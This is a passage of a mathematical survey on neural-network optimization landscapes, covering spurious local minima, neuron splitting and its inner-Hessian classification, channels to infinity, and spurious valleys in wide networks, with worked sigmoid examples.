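The bracket is a second difference. It compares the sigmoid at b′ⱼ with its values at two points equally far away on either side. The sigmoid is convex for negative arguments, so the bracket is at least zero when all three arguments are negative, and they remain negative after any small change from −1. The output weights also stay positive, so no small change can bring the loss below 6, whatever m is.

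For example, raising every input weight to 0.5 changes the predictions to about 0.68, 1 and 1.40, and the loss rises to 6.43.

Two units are enough to fit the three examples exactly:

f(x) = 31.5 σ(x ln 4 + ln 2) − 63 σ(x ln 2 − ln 2.5).

On the three inputs, the first sigmoid equals 1/3, 2/3 and 8/9, and the second equals 1/6, 2/7 and 4/9. The predictions are therefore 10.5 − 10.5 = 0, 21 − 18 = 3 and 28 − 28 = 0. A wider network can give its other units zero output weights, so every network with two or more units can fit the three points exactly, and its loss has a spurious local minimum. With three or more units, the example meets all the assumptions of the 1995 claim, so the claim is false.

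This minimum is consistent with the sound part of the 1995 argument, which is that spurious minima can lie only in a set of measure zero. All the columns of the hidden-output matrix are equal here, so the matrix has rank 1 and the point lies in that set.

The bound of 6 extends beyond a tiny neighbourhood, because the same calculation applies to a network of any width whenever every output weight is positive and every unit's weighted sum is negative on all three examples. These weights form a region of positive volume. If the starting weights and biases are independent standard normal numbers, a unit meets both requirements with probability 1/8, so all ten units of a ten-unit network do so about once in a billion starts. Training that starts in the region can also leave it.

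Within the region, the loss equals 6 exactly when all input weights are zero and the output is 1. The biases and output weights can vary as long as the output stays at 1, so the minima form a (2m − 1)-dimensional set. This set leads to points where some output weight is zero, and an arbitrarily small change from such a point can lower the loss.

### How special the labels are

For three different scalar inputs and sigmoid units, a short calculation settles which labels have a spurious local minimum. Suppose a critical point has a unit whose input weight w and output weight are both nonzero. The critical-point equations then make the residual vector orthogonal to three vectors: the unit's outputs, its slopes, and its slopes multiplied by the inputs. If these were linearly dependent, some numbers α, β and γ, not all zero, would satisfy

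ασ(z) + βσ′(z) + γxσ′(z) = 0, with z = wx + b,

at all three inputs. For the sigmoid, σ′ = σ(1 − σ) and 1 − σ(z) = 1/(1 + eᶻ). Dividing the equation by σ(z) and multiplying by 1 + eᶻ gives

αe^(wx + b) + γx + α + β = 0.

If α is not zero, the left side is strictly convex or strictly concave in x, so it is zero at no more than two inputs. If α is zero, the left side is a straight line and cannot be zero at three inputs unless β and γ are zero too. The three vectors are therefore linearly independent, and the residuals must be zero.

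A spurious local minimum of a sigmoid network also has no zero output weights, by the earlier argument based on Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling's theorem, so all its input weights must be zero. The network's output is then constant, and the residuals are orthogonal to both the constant vector and the inputs. This is possible only if the least-squares line through the labels is horizontal.

Conversely, whenever that line is horizontal and the labels are not all equal, the loss has a spurious minimum at every width of two or more, by the convexity argument. If the middle label is lower than the other two, the biases are positive, where the sigmoid is concave. For example, labels 0, 3 and 0 give a horizontal line. Changing the last label to 0.1 tilts the line, and the loss then has no spurious local minimum at any width.

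The 1995 claim is therefore true for almost all labels on three scalar examples. ReLU networks, by contrast, have spurious minima on the same data for all labels that do not lie on a straight line. For activations that are affine with nonzero slope on some interval, Christof and Kowalczyk prove that the dimension of the set of spurious minima is at least the number of parameters minus (d + 1), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs and 100 hidden units, that is at least 1,190 dimensions out of 1,201. An activation can be infinitely differentiable and still have such an interval, so smoothness alone does not rule out spurious minima.

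### Several inputs

The construction with zero input weights also works for several inputs, other activations and deeper networks. Theorem 1 of Ding and colleagues assumes that at some point a, the activation, its slope and its second derivative are all nonzero, and that the activation is twice differentiable around a. This includes sigmoid, tanh and softplus units. According to the journal version, *Suboptimal Local Minima Exist for Wide Neural Networks with Smooth Activations* (2022), such functions are dense among the continuous ones, meaning that some of them lie arbitrarily close to any continuous activation. For generic inputs with

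N > d²/2 + 3d/2,

where d does not count the constant input, some labels produce a spurious local minimum. The network can have any depth and any width, provided that its last hidden layer has at least two units.

With one hidden layer, all the input weights are again zero and all the biases equal a. If a unit's input weights change to a small vector w, the product of its outputs with the residuals is approximately

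σ(a) Σᵢ rᵢ + σ′(a) Σᵢ rᵢ(w·xᵢ) + ½σ″(a) Σᵢ rᵢ(w·xᵢ)².

Ding and colleagues choose the labels so that the residual vector is orthogonal to the constant vector, to every input coordinate and to every product of two different coordinates. This leaves only the squared coordinates, and they also choose the labels so that each squared coordinate's inner product with the residual vector has the same sign as σ″(a). The expression is then positive for every nonzero w, like the second difference in the three-point example.

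The theorem needs so many examples because the d²/2 + 3d/2 + 1 vectors in these conditions must be linearly independent. A network with one input needs 3 examples, and one with ten inputs needs 66. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, the theorem needs 308,505 examples, over five times the 60,000 training images in MNIST.

The minimum can be proved spurious without fitting the data exactly. Let all units but one reproduce the constant output, and give the remaining unit small nonzero input weights and a small negative output weight. That unit's outputs have a positive inner product with the residuals, so the negative output weight lowers the loss. This is why the theorem holds for networks too narrow to fit the data.

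For some inputs, far fewer examples are enough. Suppose one input x₀ is a weighted average Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ of other inputs, with positive weights λᵢ that add up to 1. Choose the labels so that a constant network has residual −1 on x₀, λᵢ on each xᵢ, and zero on all remaining examples. For a unit whose weighted sums lie where the sigmoid is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

Σᵢ λᵢσ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ σ(w·x₀ + b),

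and the rest of the three-point proof carries over unchanged. In the plane, four examples are enough if one input lies inside the triangle formed by the others, whereas Theorem 1 needs six.

The four XOR inputs are the corners of a square, so none is an average of the others. The constant network is a saddle for this data, as the XOR calculation showed.

The construction also fails if all inputs are scaled to the same length, because the squares of the coordinates then add up to the same number on every example. Since the residuals sum to zero, multiplying each residual by its example's squared coordinates and summing over all examples and coordinates also gives zero, so the sums for individual coordinates can't all be positive. The theorem does not apply to such inputs because they are not generic, but the loss could still have spurious minima with nonzero input weights.

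*On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems* (Christof, 2020) covers N > d + 1, where generic inputs first become linearly dependent. For differentiable activations, it shows that every weight setting in a certain subspace is a saddle or a spurious local minimum for uncountably many choices of labels. The theorem does not determine which. The XOR inputs and the triangle with a point inside it, both with d = 2 and N = 4, show that the constant networks can be either.

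### A penalty on the weights

Christof also proved that penalising weight size does not remove spurious minima in general. With more than (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 examples and a twice differentiable activation, there is an open set of labels and penalty strengths for which the penalised loss has a spurious local minimum. The theorem covers networks of any depth, and the penalty can be a sum of squares or of absolute values.

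A variant of the three-point example shows how this happens. It shifts the labels down by 1, to −1, 2 and −1, and adds λ times the sum of all squared weights and biases to the sum of squared errors. When every parameter is zero, the network outputs 0, the residuals are again 1, −2 and 1, and the loss is 6. After a small change in the parameters, only the inner product of the residuals and the predictions can lower the loss. It equals Σⱼ vⱼ times a second difference of the sigmoid near 0, which is fourth order in the parameters because the sigmoid's second derivative is 0 at 0. The penalty is second order and outweighs it, so the zero network is a strict local minimum for every λ > 0.

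With three units, a third unit with zero input weight and bias and an output weight of −2 lowers the exact fit given above by 1. The squares of all the parameters then sum to about 4,969. For λ below about 0.0012, the penalised loss of this fit is less than 6, so the minimum at zero is spurious. The Hessian at zero is positive definite, so a local minimum remains nearby if the labels or λ change slightly. Without the penalty, almost any change to the labels removes the spurious minima on three scalar examples.

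### Spurious minima for an open set of labels

Ding and colleagues wanted an unpenalised example that persists under small changes in the data. Their Theorem 3 covers networks with one scalar input, sigmoid units and at least as many hidden units as examples. It shows that, for almost all inputs, the loss has a spurious local minimum for a set of label vectors of positive measure. The introduction states this result for N ≥ 5, where N is the number of examples, but the theorem is stated for N > 5, and its proof needs at least six examples because it uses six linearly independent vectors.

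The proof starts from a single unit, vσ(wx + b). Let zᵢ = wxᵢ + b. At a critical point with v ≠ 0, the residuals are orthogonal to the vectors with entries σ(zᵢ), σ′(zᵢ) and xᵢσ′(zᵢ). Ding and colleagues choose labels for which the residuals are also orthogonal to xᵢσ″(zᵢ), while their products with σ″(zᵢ) and xᵢ²σ″(zᵢ) have the same sign as v. For small changes Δw and Δb, the product of the residuals with the change in predictions is then approximately

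½v Σᵢ rᵢσ″(zᵢ)(Δb + xᵢΔw)²,

which is positive unless both changes are zero. If only v changes, this product is zero, but the predictions move and the loss rises by the square of that movement. The point is therefore a strict local minimum of the one-unit network.

If the training loss has a strict local minimum, it still has a local minimum nearby after any sufficiently small change to the inputs and labels. The proof is the same sphere argument which shows that the loss on a large sample has local minima near the strict minima of the population loss. The one-unit network therefore has a local minimum with positive loss for every data set close enough to the original.

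Finally, Ding and colleagues widen the network by replacing the unit with m copies that have the same w and b, and dividing v among them in positive shares. When the copies' weights change slightly, the change in the predictions is a sum of m changes, each proportional to one that the single unit could make. Each has a non-negative inner product with the residuals, so their sum does too, and the loss cannot fall. The wide network can fit the labels exactly because m ≥ N, so the minimum is spurious.

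A network with one unit needs at least four examples to have such a minimum, because with three examples the three orthogonality conditions force the residuals to zero. The theorem leaves open whether four or five examples can produce spurious minima for an open set of labels. The set of labels it covers has positive measure but may not include most labels, and the proof gives no estimate of its size. Sun and colleagues raised the possibility that choosing the labels might remove spurious minima, for instance by label smoothing, which replaces hard class labels with slightly softer ones. Theorem 3 shows that sufficiently small changes to the labels cannot always remove them.

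Petzka and Sminchisescu construct spurious local minima in wide sigmoid networks by starting from a trained narrow one. They generate labels from a network with one input and two hidden units, so any network with at least two hidden units can fit them exactly. They then train a network with one hidden unit on these labels, which can end at an isolated local minimum with positive loss. If the sum of rᵢvσ″(zᵢ)xᵢ² is positive there, copying the unit gives a local minimum of a wider network, and repeating the step gives one at any larger width. They rely on numerical experiments for a suitable starting minimum, and report that one is easy to find.

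This refuted Nguyen and Hein's conjecture that all local minima are global in the extremely wide networks they studied. Petzka and Sminchisescu extended the construction to deep networks, where copying a unit has to meet a further condition. They found that copying a unit in a layer before the last hidden one usually produces saddles instead of minima.

They call their shallow examples extremely degenerate because all hidden units have identical input weights, which is easy to see by looking at the weights. They consider the chance that training from a proper random start ends at such a minimum to be vanishingly small. Starting from a narrow network with several different units and copying only a few of them gives spurious minima that are much harder to recognise.

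The copying step also works with more than one input. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, classified the points it produces in networks with smooth units and any number of inputs. The curvature at a narrow network's local minimum determines whether any of its copies in a wider network are local minima. Their result requires a narrow network that already has a suitable minimum, but it does not require N to exceed a multiple of d² or the labels to satisfy exact equations. Whether such a minimum exists for typical labels when d is large compared with √N is a separate question.

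## Copying hidden units: which copies of a local minimum stay minima, 2000 to 2026

In the three-point example, every hidden unit has the same input weights, so a single unit could compute the same function as the wide network. Neuron splitting generalizes this construction. It replaces a hidden unit that has input weights w and output weight v with several copies that keep w and have output weights λ₁v, λ₂v, and so on. The λⱼ sum to 1, but individual λⱼ can be negative or greater than 1. For example, a unit with output weight 2 can become two units with output weights 1 and 1, or 5 and −3.

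Splitting a hidden unit into copies that share its output weight does not change the function or the loss. It also turns a critical point into a critical point of the wider network, because each copy's output-weight equation is the same as the original unit's, and its hidden-weight equation is the original's multiplied by the copy's share λⱼ. The shares only have to sum to 1, so splitting a unit with a nonzero output weight into k copies turns one critical point into a (k − 1)-dimensional family of critical points with the same loss. Some of these points may be local minima and others saddles.

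### Lines of critical points

Fukumizu and Amari introduced this construction in a paper circulated in 1999 and published in 2000. They started from a theorem by Sussmann, which gives the three cases in which a tanh network with one fewer hidden unit could compute the same function: some unit has output weight zero, some unit has zero input weights and so gives a constant output, or two units have identical or exactly opposite input weights and biases.

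Each case adds a unit without changing the function, but the new point need not be critical. If the new unit has output weight zero and arbitrary input weights w, the point is critical only if Σᵢ rᵢσ(w·xᵢ) = 0, which generally does not hold. A constant unit satisfies this equation because an output bias makes the residuals rᵢ sum to zero, but Fukumizu and Amari proved that adding a constant unit with output weight zero always gives a saddle. A copy of an existing unit also satisfies the equation, and it can give a local minimum.

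For two copies, with shares λ and 1 − λ, the answer depends on the matrix

H = v Σᵢ rᵢ σ″(w·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where v and w belong to the unit before splitting and xᵢ includes the constant input for the bias. Suppose that the narrow network is at a local minimum with a positive definite Hessian. If H is positive definite, the points with λ strictly between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest of the line consists of saddles. If H is negative definite, the minima are the points with λ < 0 or λ > 1. If H has eigenvalues of both signs, the whole line consists of saddles.

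With one input and no biases, H is a single number, so unless it is zero, part of the line consists of local minima. With more inputs, all of H's eigenvalues must have the same sign for this to happen.

Fukumizu and Amari thought these lines could explain plateaus, the long periods in which the training error barely falls before it drops suddenly. Nearby weights move toward the segment of minima. Training that updates the weights after each example then moves randomly along the segment, because the gradients of single examples are not zero there. Eventually it reaches the saddles on the line and escapes. Gradient descent on the total loss lacks this noise, so it stays at the point it reaches on the segment.

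### How many families there are

Two 2021 papers by Yaoyu Zhang and colleagues used the name "embedding principle" for the fact that the loss of a wide network contains the critical points of all narrower ones. The same year, Şimşek and colleagues studied how many families of critical points arise this way. The number grows factorially with the width, according to *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025).

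Suppose a nine-unit network is at a critical point where all its units have different input weights and nonzero output weights. To extend this point to ten units by copying, we make each of the ten units a copy of one of the nine, with each of the nine copied at least once. There are 10! × 9/2, or about 16.3 million, ways to do this, and each gives a separate line of critical points. A critical point with ten different units appears 10! times, about 3.6 million, once for each ordering of the units. For width m, the ratio between the two counts is (m − 1)/2.

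### The classification of 2026

In June 2026, Ding and colleagues classified the points of these families for any number of copies, in networks with one output and twice continuously differentiable activations. They call H the unit's inner Hessian. It is one of the two parts of the second derivative of the loss with respect to w. The other part comes from the squared change in the predictions and is never negative.

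The inner Hessian matters because copies can move in ways that a single unit cannot. Let copy j change its input weights by a small vector uⱼ, and choose the vectors so that Σⱼ λⱼuⱼ = 0. The first-order changes in the predictions then cancel, so the squared change is only fourth order. What remains is the product of the residuals with the second-order change, and the loss changes by approximately

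½ Σⱼ λⱼ uⱼᵀHuⱼ.

Theorem 1 starts from any local minimum of the narrow network with positive loss, even one whose Hessian is singular.

| Inner Hessian of the split unit | Local minima | Saddles |
|---|---|---|
| Positive definite | All shares positive | Every other choice of shares |
| Negative definite | One share positive, all others negative | Every other choice of shares |
| Eigenvalues of both signs | None | Every choice of shares |

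The saddles follow from the formula. Suppose that H has a positive eigenvalue with eigenvector u and that some share is negative. Let S be the sum of the positive shares and −T the sum of the negative ones, so that S = 1 + T. If the copies with positive shares move by u/S and those with negative shares by u/T, the first-order changes cancel and the loss changes by ½(1/S − 1/T)uᵀHu, which is negative because S > T.

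Suppose H has a negative eigenvalue with eigenvector u, and two copies have positive shares λ₁ and λ₂. Moving them by u/λ₁ and −u/λ₂ changes the loss by ½(1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂)uᵀHu, which is again negative. Every choice of shares includes either a share that is not positive or two positive shares, so an inner Hessian with eigenvalues of both signs always gives a saddle. This holds even when a share is exactly zero, because a tiny transfer of output weight between copies makes that share negative or positive without changing the loss.

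Ding and colleagues prove that a point is a local minimum when H is positive definite and all shares are positive. After any small change, they merge the copies into one unit with the sum of their output weights and the weighted average of their input weights. Since H is positive definite, the product of the residuals with the unit's contribution is convex near w, so merging cannot raise the loss. The merged network is a small change from the narrow one, which was at a local minimum, so its loss cannot be lower than the narrow network's, and neither can the loss before merging.

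The parabola unit σ(t) = −(t − 1)²/8, which has a spurious minimum at v = w = 1, can be checked by hand. At that minimum the residual is −1 and σ″ is −¼, so H = ¼. After a split with two positive output weights, the output is never positive, so the loss for the label 1 stays at 1 or above. With output weights 1.5 and −0.5, even a small move of the second unit's input weight away from 1 makes the output positive and lowers the loss.

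### When the inner Hessian is singular or zero

Theorem 1 leaves out inner Hessians that have a zero eigenvalue and whose other eigenvalues all have the same sign. Theorem 2 partly covers them. If H is not zero, every split is a saddle unless the shares are all positive, or one is positive and all the others are negative. Ten nonzero shares that add up to 1 can have 1,023 sign patterns, of which 1,012 always give a saddle.

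If H is zero, Theorem 3 uses a weaker property. A unit is "locally effective" if an arbitrarily small change to its input weights makes Σᵢ rᵢσ(w·xᵢ) nonzero. Splitting such a unit always produces some saddles. For example, if one copy gets a share of zero, its input weights can change without affecting the loss. Once a change makes the sum nonzero, giving that copy a small output weight opposite in sign to the sum lowers the loss.

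In a network of sigmoid units with biases, trained on distinct inputs, every unit is locally effective at every critical point with positive loss. This holds for the same reason that no unit has a zero output weight at a spurious minimum. Splitting any unit at a spurious minimum therefore produces saddles.

In the opposite case, small changes to a unit's input weights do not change its outputs on the training set. Copies of the unit then affect the network only through the sum of their output weights, so every split of a local minimum is a local minimum. A unit can behave this way if its activation is constant on some interval. Ding and colleagues note a small gap between the two cases, where the unit's outputs change but the sum stays at zero.

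Saddles of the narrow network produce only saddles in the wider one (Theorem 4). Any small change that lowers the narrow network's loss can be reproduced in the wider network. All the copies change their input weights by the same amount and divide the change in output weight in proportion to their shares of that weight, so both networks still compute the same function.

### The three-point example with two units

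The three-point example, with labels 0, 3 and 0 on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, is a case of the general construction that Ding and colleagues published in 2019. It falls into the gap in Theorem 1. Its single-unit version has input weight 0, bias −1 and output weight 1 + e ≈ 3.718, with residuals 1, −2 and 1 and a sum of squared errors of 6. The factor vσ″(−1) is about 0.338. Because the residuals sum to zero and are orthogonal to the inputs, the only nonzero entry of the inner Hessian is

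0.338 × Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ² ≈ 0.676,

which belongs to the input weight. The entries for the bias are zero, so H is positive semidefinite but not positive definite. For two copies, Theorem 2 settles only the points where one share is zero.

The other points behave as they do when H is positive definite. If both output weights are positive, the point is a local minimum by the earlier convexity argument. If one is negative, the point is not a local minimum, because the descent argument above needs only one positive eigenvalue.

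Take the output weights 4.718 and −1, which still add up to 3.718. To keep the first-order changes in balance, the second unit's input weight must change 4.718 times as much as the first unit's. Changing the two input weights to 0.212 and 1 gives the predictions

- 0.963 at x = −1,
- 1.000 at x = 0,
- 0.975 at x = 1.

Both outer predictions have moved towards their label of 0, and the sum of squared errors has fallen from 6 to 5.88. For small changes, the loss falls by about 0.143 times the square of the second unit's input weight, so it decreases as soon as that weight moves away from 0.

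Two equal output weights of 1.859 give the same constant function, with a loss of 6. Moving the two input weights apart to 0.5 and −0.5 raises both outer predictions to 1.04 and the loss to 6.17. Shifting output weight from one unit to the other leads from the minimum to the saddle, and the loss stays at 6 along the whole path.

### What an extra unit changes

Copying the single unit at this minimum creates a path of constant loss, along which output weight shifts from one copy to the other until one has none. The loss can fall from the end of that path, but the copied point itself is still a local minimum. The same is true at every larger width when all the copies' shares of the output weight are positive. The gradient is zero along the path, so gradient descent on the total loss does not follow it. The classification does not cover valleys and basins, so it does not determine whether descent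 beyond the path reaches a global minimum.

The spurious minimum that Zimmermann and colleagues found for a three-unit ReLU teacher survives at every width in the same way.

If a unit's inner Hessian has eigenvalues of both signs, every copy of the minimum made by splitting that unit is a saddle. Experiments by Martinelli and colleagues suggest that this is common in networks with biases. They trained networks with one to five hidden units on a target with two inputs. Without biases, between 10% and 30% of the runs ended at a point where at least two units had the same input weights. With biases, almost all of these stable points disappeared. A bias adds a row and a column to the inner Hessian, which makes it harder for all the eigenvalues to have the same sign.

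Several outputs also make minima less likely to survive. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, showed this for networks in which v and each residual rᵢ are vectors. Split v equally between two copies. Add a small vector ξ to one copy's output weights and subtract it from the other's, and move their input weights by η and −η. The product of the residuals with the change in the predictions then contains the term

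2 Σᵢ (ξ·rᵢ) σ′(w·xᵢ)(η·xᵢ).

The cross term between ξ and η changes sign when η does, and it outweighs the inner Hessian term when η is much smaller than ξ. With one output, the hidden-weight equation makes the cross term always zero. With several outputs, the equation guarantees this only when ξ is parallel to v. Fukumizu and colleagues proved that if the inner Hessian is definite and the cross term is not always zero, every split with nonzero shares is a saddle.

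For ReLU networks, adding hidden units that are inactive on every training example always preserves a local minimum. The output weights of the added units can take any value.

A 2019 algorithm by Lemeng Wu and colleagues uses the new descent directions. It trains a narrow network until the loss stops falling, then splits units to find a direction that lowers the loss further.

### Near-copies with diverging output weights

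Martinelli and colleagues followed training from points close to these lines of saddles. In one experiment they trained a network with four inputs and three hidden units to a local minimum, split one unit into two copies, and moved slightly off the line in the direction of most negative curvature. On one side, training reached another minimum at finite weights. On the other side, it entered what they call a channel to infinity, where the input weights of the two copies converge to each other again while their output weights grow without limit, one positive and one negative, and the loss falls more and more slowly.

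If the input weights are w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a vector of length 1, and the output weights are c/2 + a/(2ε) and c/2 − a/(2ε), the pair computes in the limit of small ε

cσ(w·x) + a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x).

The second term is a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input by a gate, here the slope of the activation. Martinet and Bungert describe this limit for functions that a network can approach but not represent. Near-copies of a unit with very large output weights can compute functions that exact copies cannot.

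Along a channel, the loss exceeds its limiting value by an amount proportional to ε², where ε is the distance between the two units. Doubling the output weights halves ε and removes three quarters of that excess, but the slope of the loss with respect to the output weights shrinks in proportion to ε³. The curvature across the channel grows like 1/ε². Gradient descent with step size s becomes unstable where the largest curvature exceeds 2/s, so it gets stuck at an ε proportional to √s, and a step size 100 times smaller brings the units only ten times closer.

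Martinelli and colleagues trained networks with softplus units and biases from ordinary random starts. Training reached channels with substantial probability on every data set they tried, and more often when the target function was rougher. These runs appear to have ended at a flat local minimum, but the gradient there is small, not zero. Experiments that count stalled runs as local minima can therefore include points that are not critical.

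Martinelli and colleagues' numerical solver never stopped inside a channel, and the loss kept falling when they repeatedly reduced ε by hand. They did not prove in general that the loss has a local minimum at the end of a channel, but they calculated the limit for one small case. In that case, two units without biases fit a target with two steep steps under the population loss, and the activation is the error function, an S-shaped curve like tanh. The line of exact copies has a stable segment where both shares are positive, and two channels lead to minima at infinity. One of these minima has the lowest loss of all, so no finite weights attain the best fit.

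In their larger experiments, the final losses in channels were distributed much like those at finite minima.

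## What large width does guarantee, 2018 to 2026

In the three-point example, the flat set around the spurious minimum leads to points from which the loss can fall. In 2018, two groups proved more generally that a network with at least N hidden units can have spurious local minima, but that from each one there is a path out along which the loss never increases.

### Valleys and basins

Suppose a function of one variable t falls to height 1 at t = −3, stays at 1 until t = −1, falls to 0 at t = 1 and then rises. Every point with −3 ≤ t < −1 is a spurious local minimum, but moving right along the flat stretch leads down to the global minimum. If we add a hill of height 2 between −1 and 1, the flat stretch stays the same, but every way out of it goes uphill. Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, use two similar pictures to distinguish harmless flat minima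 from harmful ones.

A bad basin is a compact set of weights that contains no global minimum and has strictly higher loss at all nearby points outside it. With the hill, the interval from −3 to −1 is a bad basin. Without the hill, there is no bad basin, because the loss is lower just past the right-hand end of the flat stretch.

*Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) uses a related notion, the spurious valley. For a given level c, the weights whose loss is at most c may form several disconnected regions, and a region that contains no global minimum is a spurious valley. The function with the hill has a spurious valley at c = 1, and the function without the hill has none at any level.

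A function without spurious valleys has no bad basins, but a function without bad basins can still have a spurious valley, because a valley can be unbounded. Suppose a function of t falls towards 1 as t goes to −∞, has a hill in the middle and reaches 0 on the other side. It has a spurious valley but no bad basin, and descent that starts to the left of the hill sends t to −∞. To prove that a loss has no spurious valleys, one shows that a continuous path leads from every setting of the weights to a global minimum without the loss ever rising.

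### At least N units

Venturi and colleagues proved that a one-hidden-layer network with m ≥ N units has no spurious valley for any continuous activation, even with several outputs. They did not assume exact learning or linearly independent inputs.

For one output and the squared loss, the proof is a construction in three steps. Let q ≤ N be the largest rank that the hidden-output matrix H can have at any width.

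- Suppose that H has rank r < q. Choose r units whose columns are linearly independent. The column of every other unit is a combination of these, so the chosen units can gradually take over its output weight while the predictions stay the same. In the end, the other m − r units have output weight zero.
- The input weights of those units no longer affect the output. Move them until H has rank q, which is possible because m ≥ q. The loss still has not changed.
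- Move the output weights in a straight line to their least-squares optimum. The loss is convex in v, so it never rises on the way. Since H has rank q, this optimum is the best fit that any choice of hidden weights allows.

If hidden units with the given activation can fit any labels on the given inputs, as sigmoid units with biases can when the inputs are distinct, then q = N and the path ends at an exact fit. For linear units, q ≤ d and the path ends at the best linear fit.

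Li and colleagues proved a weaker conclusion for networks of any depth. The loss has no bad basin if the last hidden layer has at least N units, the activations are continuous, and some input coordinate takes a different value on every example. Their proof starts from the sound part of Yu and Chen's argument, Property PT, which holds for suitable analytic activations. Property PT rules out both bad basins and strict spurious minima, because a strictly decreasing path that starts close enough to either cannot cross the higher loss around it.

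For some activations, small changes to the weights cannot give H full rank. With one input, no bias and σ(t) = tᵏ, every unit's outputs on two examples are a multiple of (x₁ᵏ, x₂ᵏ), so H never has rank 2. Li and colleagues cover such cases by approximation, since every continuous activation is a limit of analytic ones for which the argument works. If the original activation gave a bad basin, its barrier would have positive height, so a close enough approximation would have a bad basin too, which the argument rules out.

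The same trick cannot rule out spurious local minima. For one example and one unit with activation −(t − 1)²/8 − ε, the loss has no spurious minimum for any ε > 0, because the activation is never zero. At ε = 0, the slope of the loss at v = w = 1 vanishes, and that point becomes a spurious minimum.

Sun and colleagues report a 2019 theorem by Quynh Nguyen that rules out spurious valleys in deep networks whose last hidden layer has at least N units. The theorem requires distinct training examples and an activation that is strictly monotonic, takes every real value, and is not a weighted sum of shifted copies of itself. Sigmoid, tanh and ReLU units fail because their outputs are bounded on at least one side. Linear units fail because t is the average of t − 1 and t + 1. The leaky ReLU qualifies. For one hidden layer, the theorem of Venturi and colleagues already covers all these activations.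 Sun and colleagues left open whether a single result for deep networks could combine Nguyen's stronger conclusion with Li and colleagues' weaker assumptions.

### One unit fewer

The threshold N is sharp in one sense. For any N different scalar inputs, Li and colleagues constructed labels and an activation for which a network with N − 1 units has a strict spurious minimum, which is a bad basin consisting of a single point.

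With N − 1 units, the columns of H span at most an (N − 1)-dimensional space, so some nonzero vector a is orthogonal to all of them. Li and colleagues choose the labels so that the residual vector is a positive multiple of a. Changing only the output weights then moves the predictions perpendicular to the residuals, which raises the loss. They also choose the slope and curvature of the activation at the relevant points so that any small change to a unit's input weight gives its outputs a positive inner product with a. Because all output weights are positive, this also raises the loss.

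They give a smaller example with an ordinary activation, Swish, which is t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The network is a single unit without a bias, v·Swish(wx), trained on three examples with inputs 0.1, 2 and 3 and labels of about −99.95, −1.18 and 6.51. The point v = w = 1 is a strict local minimum with a summed squared error of about 10,022. The weights w = −12.8 and v = 359 reduce the error to about 44 by fitting the first example almost exactly and outputting practically zero on the other two.

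These networks have no output bias. A bias counts as one more hidden unit, so the construction of Venturi and colleagues also works with N − 1 hidden units and a bias.

A network without large width can have spurious local minima even when some weights fit the data exactly. Safran and Shamir's student network with six ReLU units and fixed output weights has a strict spurious minimum on large samples, although the teacher's weights fit every example.

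Li and colleagues saw a practical reason to study narrow networks. Engineers can remove most of the weights of a trained wide network with little loss of accuracy, so a small network can fit the data. The same small network often does much worse when trained from random weights, which suggests that the problem is optimization rather than a lack of capacity.

The population loss has infinitely many inputs to fit, so no finite width corresponds to N. Venturi and colleagues proved that with two or more inputs and ReLU, softplus or sigmoid units, for every width some data distributions produce spurious valleys. These valleys have positive volume, and the barriers around them can be arbitrarily high. Polynomial activations are an exception because their units span a finite-dimensional space. With σ(t) = t² and one output, 2d + 1 units are enough to rule out spurious valleys for every data distribution.

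These distributions are worst cases. Venturi and colleagues showed that if ReLU units start with random input weights and biases, and the target function is sufficiently regular, then changing only the output weights can very probably bring the loss to within roughly 1/m of its lowest possible value without ever increasing it. Any valley that obstructs this path therefore lies at low loss.

### A path out of the three-point minimum

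The three-point example, with labels 0, 3 and 0, has a spurious minimum with a loss of 6. At this minimum, every sigmoid unit has input weight 0 and bias −1, and the output weights add up to 3.718. With three units, the width equals N, so the theorem applies.

The columns of H are all equal, so changing the output weights to (3.718, 0, 0), which puts all the weight on unit 1, keeps the output at 1 on every example and the loss at 6. Units 2 and 3 now have zero output weight, so changing their input weights and biases doesn't change the loss. We can therefore give unit 2 the input weight ln 4 and the bias ln 2, and unit 3 the input weight ln 2 and the bias −ln 2.5. These are the two units of the exact fit given earlier, where their output weights are 31.5 and −63.

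Finally, move the output weights in a straight line from (3.718, 0, 0) to (0, 31.5, −63). After a fraction s of the way, the prediction on each example is 1 − s plus s times its label, so the loss is

6(1 − s)².

The loss falls from 6 to 1.5 at the halfway point and to 0 at the end. It starts falling as soon as the output weight of unit 3 turns negative and that of unit 2 turns positive.

### Why a path does not guarantee successful training

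Gradient descent does not look for such paths, and it can often miss them even at N = m = 1.

For the ReLU unit with output weight v, trained on x = 1 with label 1, every point with w < 0 is a spurious local minimum. None of these points lies in a spurious valley, because moving v to 0, then raising w to 1 and then raising v to 1 never increases the loss. But gradient descent started at any of them never moves.

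Smooth units can fail in the same way. The parabola unit σ(t) = −(t − 1)²/8, trained on the same example, has spurious local minima at w = 1 for every v > 0. A path leads out of them: lower v to −8 with w at 1, which keeps the loss at 1, then lower w to 0, which brings it down to 0. Continuous-time gradient descent keeps (w − 1)²/2 − v² constant, as an earlier calculation showed. If it starts with

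v > |w − 1|/√2,

this quantity is negative, so v can never reach zero. While v is positive the output is at most 0, which pulls w towards 1, and training ends at a spurious minimum. These starting points form a wedge of about 110 degrees around the half-line of minima, or 30% of all directions from the point w = 1, v = 0. The spurious minima have zero area, the loss has no spurious valley, and training still fails from 30% of the plane.

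Venturi and colleagues stated that their theorem gives no information about how gradient descent performs. Li and colleagues argued that basins are nevertheless a greater threat than flat minima, because added noise or a penalty on the weights may free training from a flat minimum but not from a basin. Sun and colleagues conjectured that with generic inputs, a number of weights proportional to N and standard random initialization, gradient descent very probably reaches a loss close to zero. They considered the absence of valleys and basins evidence for this, but not proof.

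### Gradient descent in very wide networks

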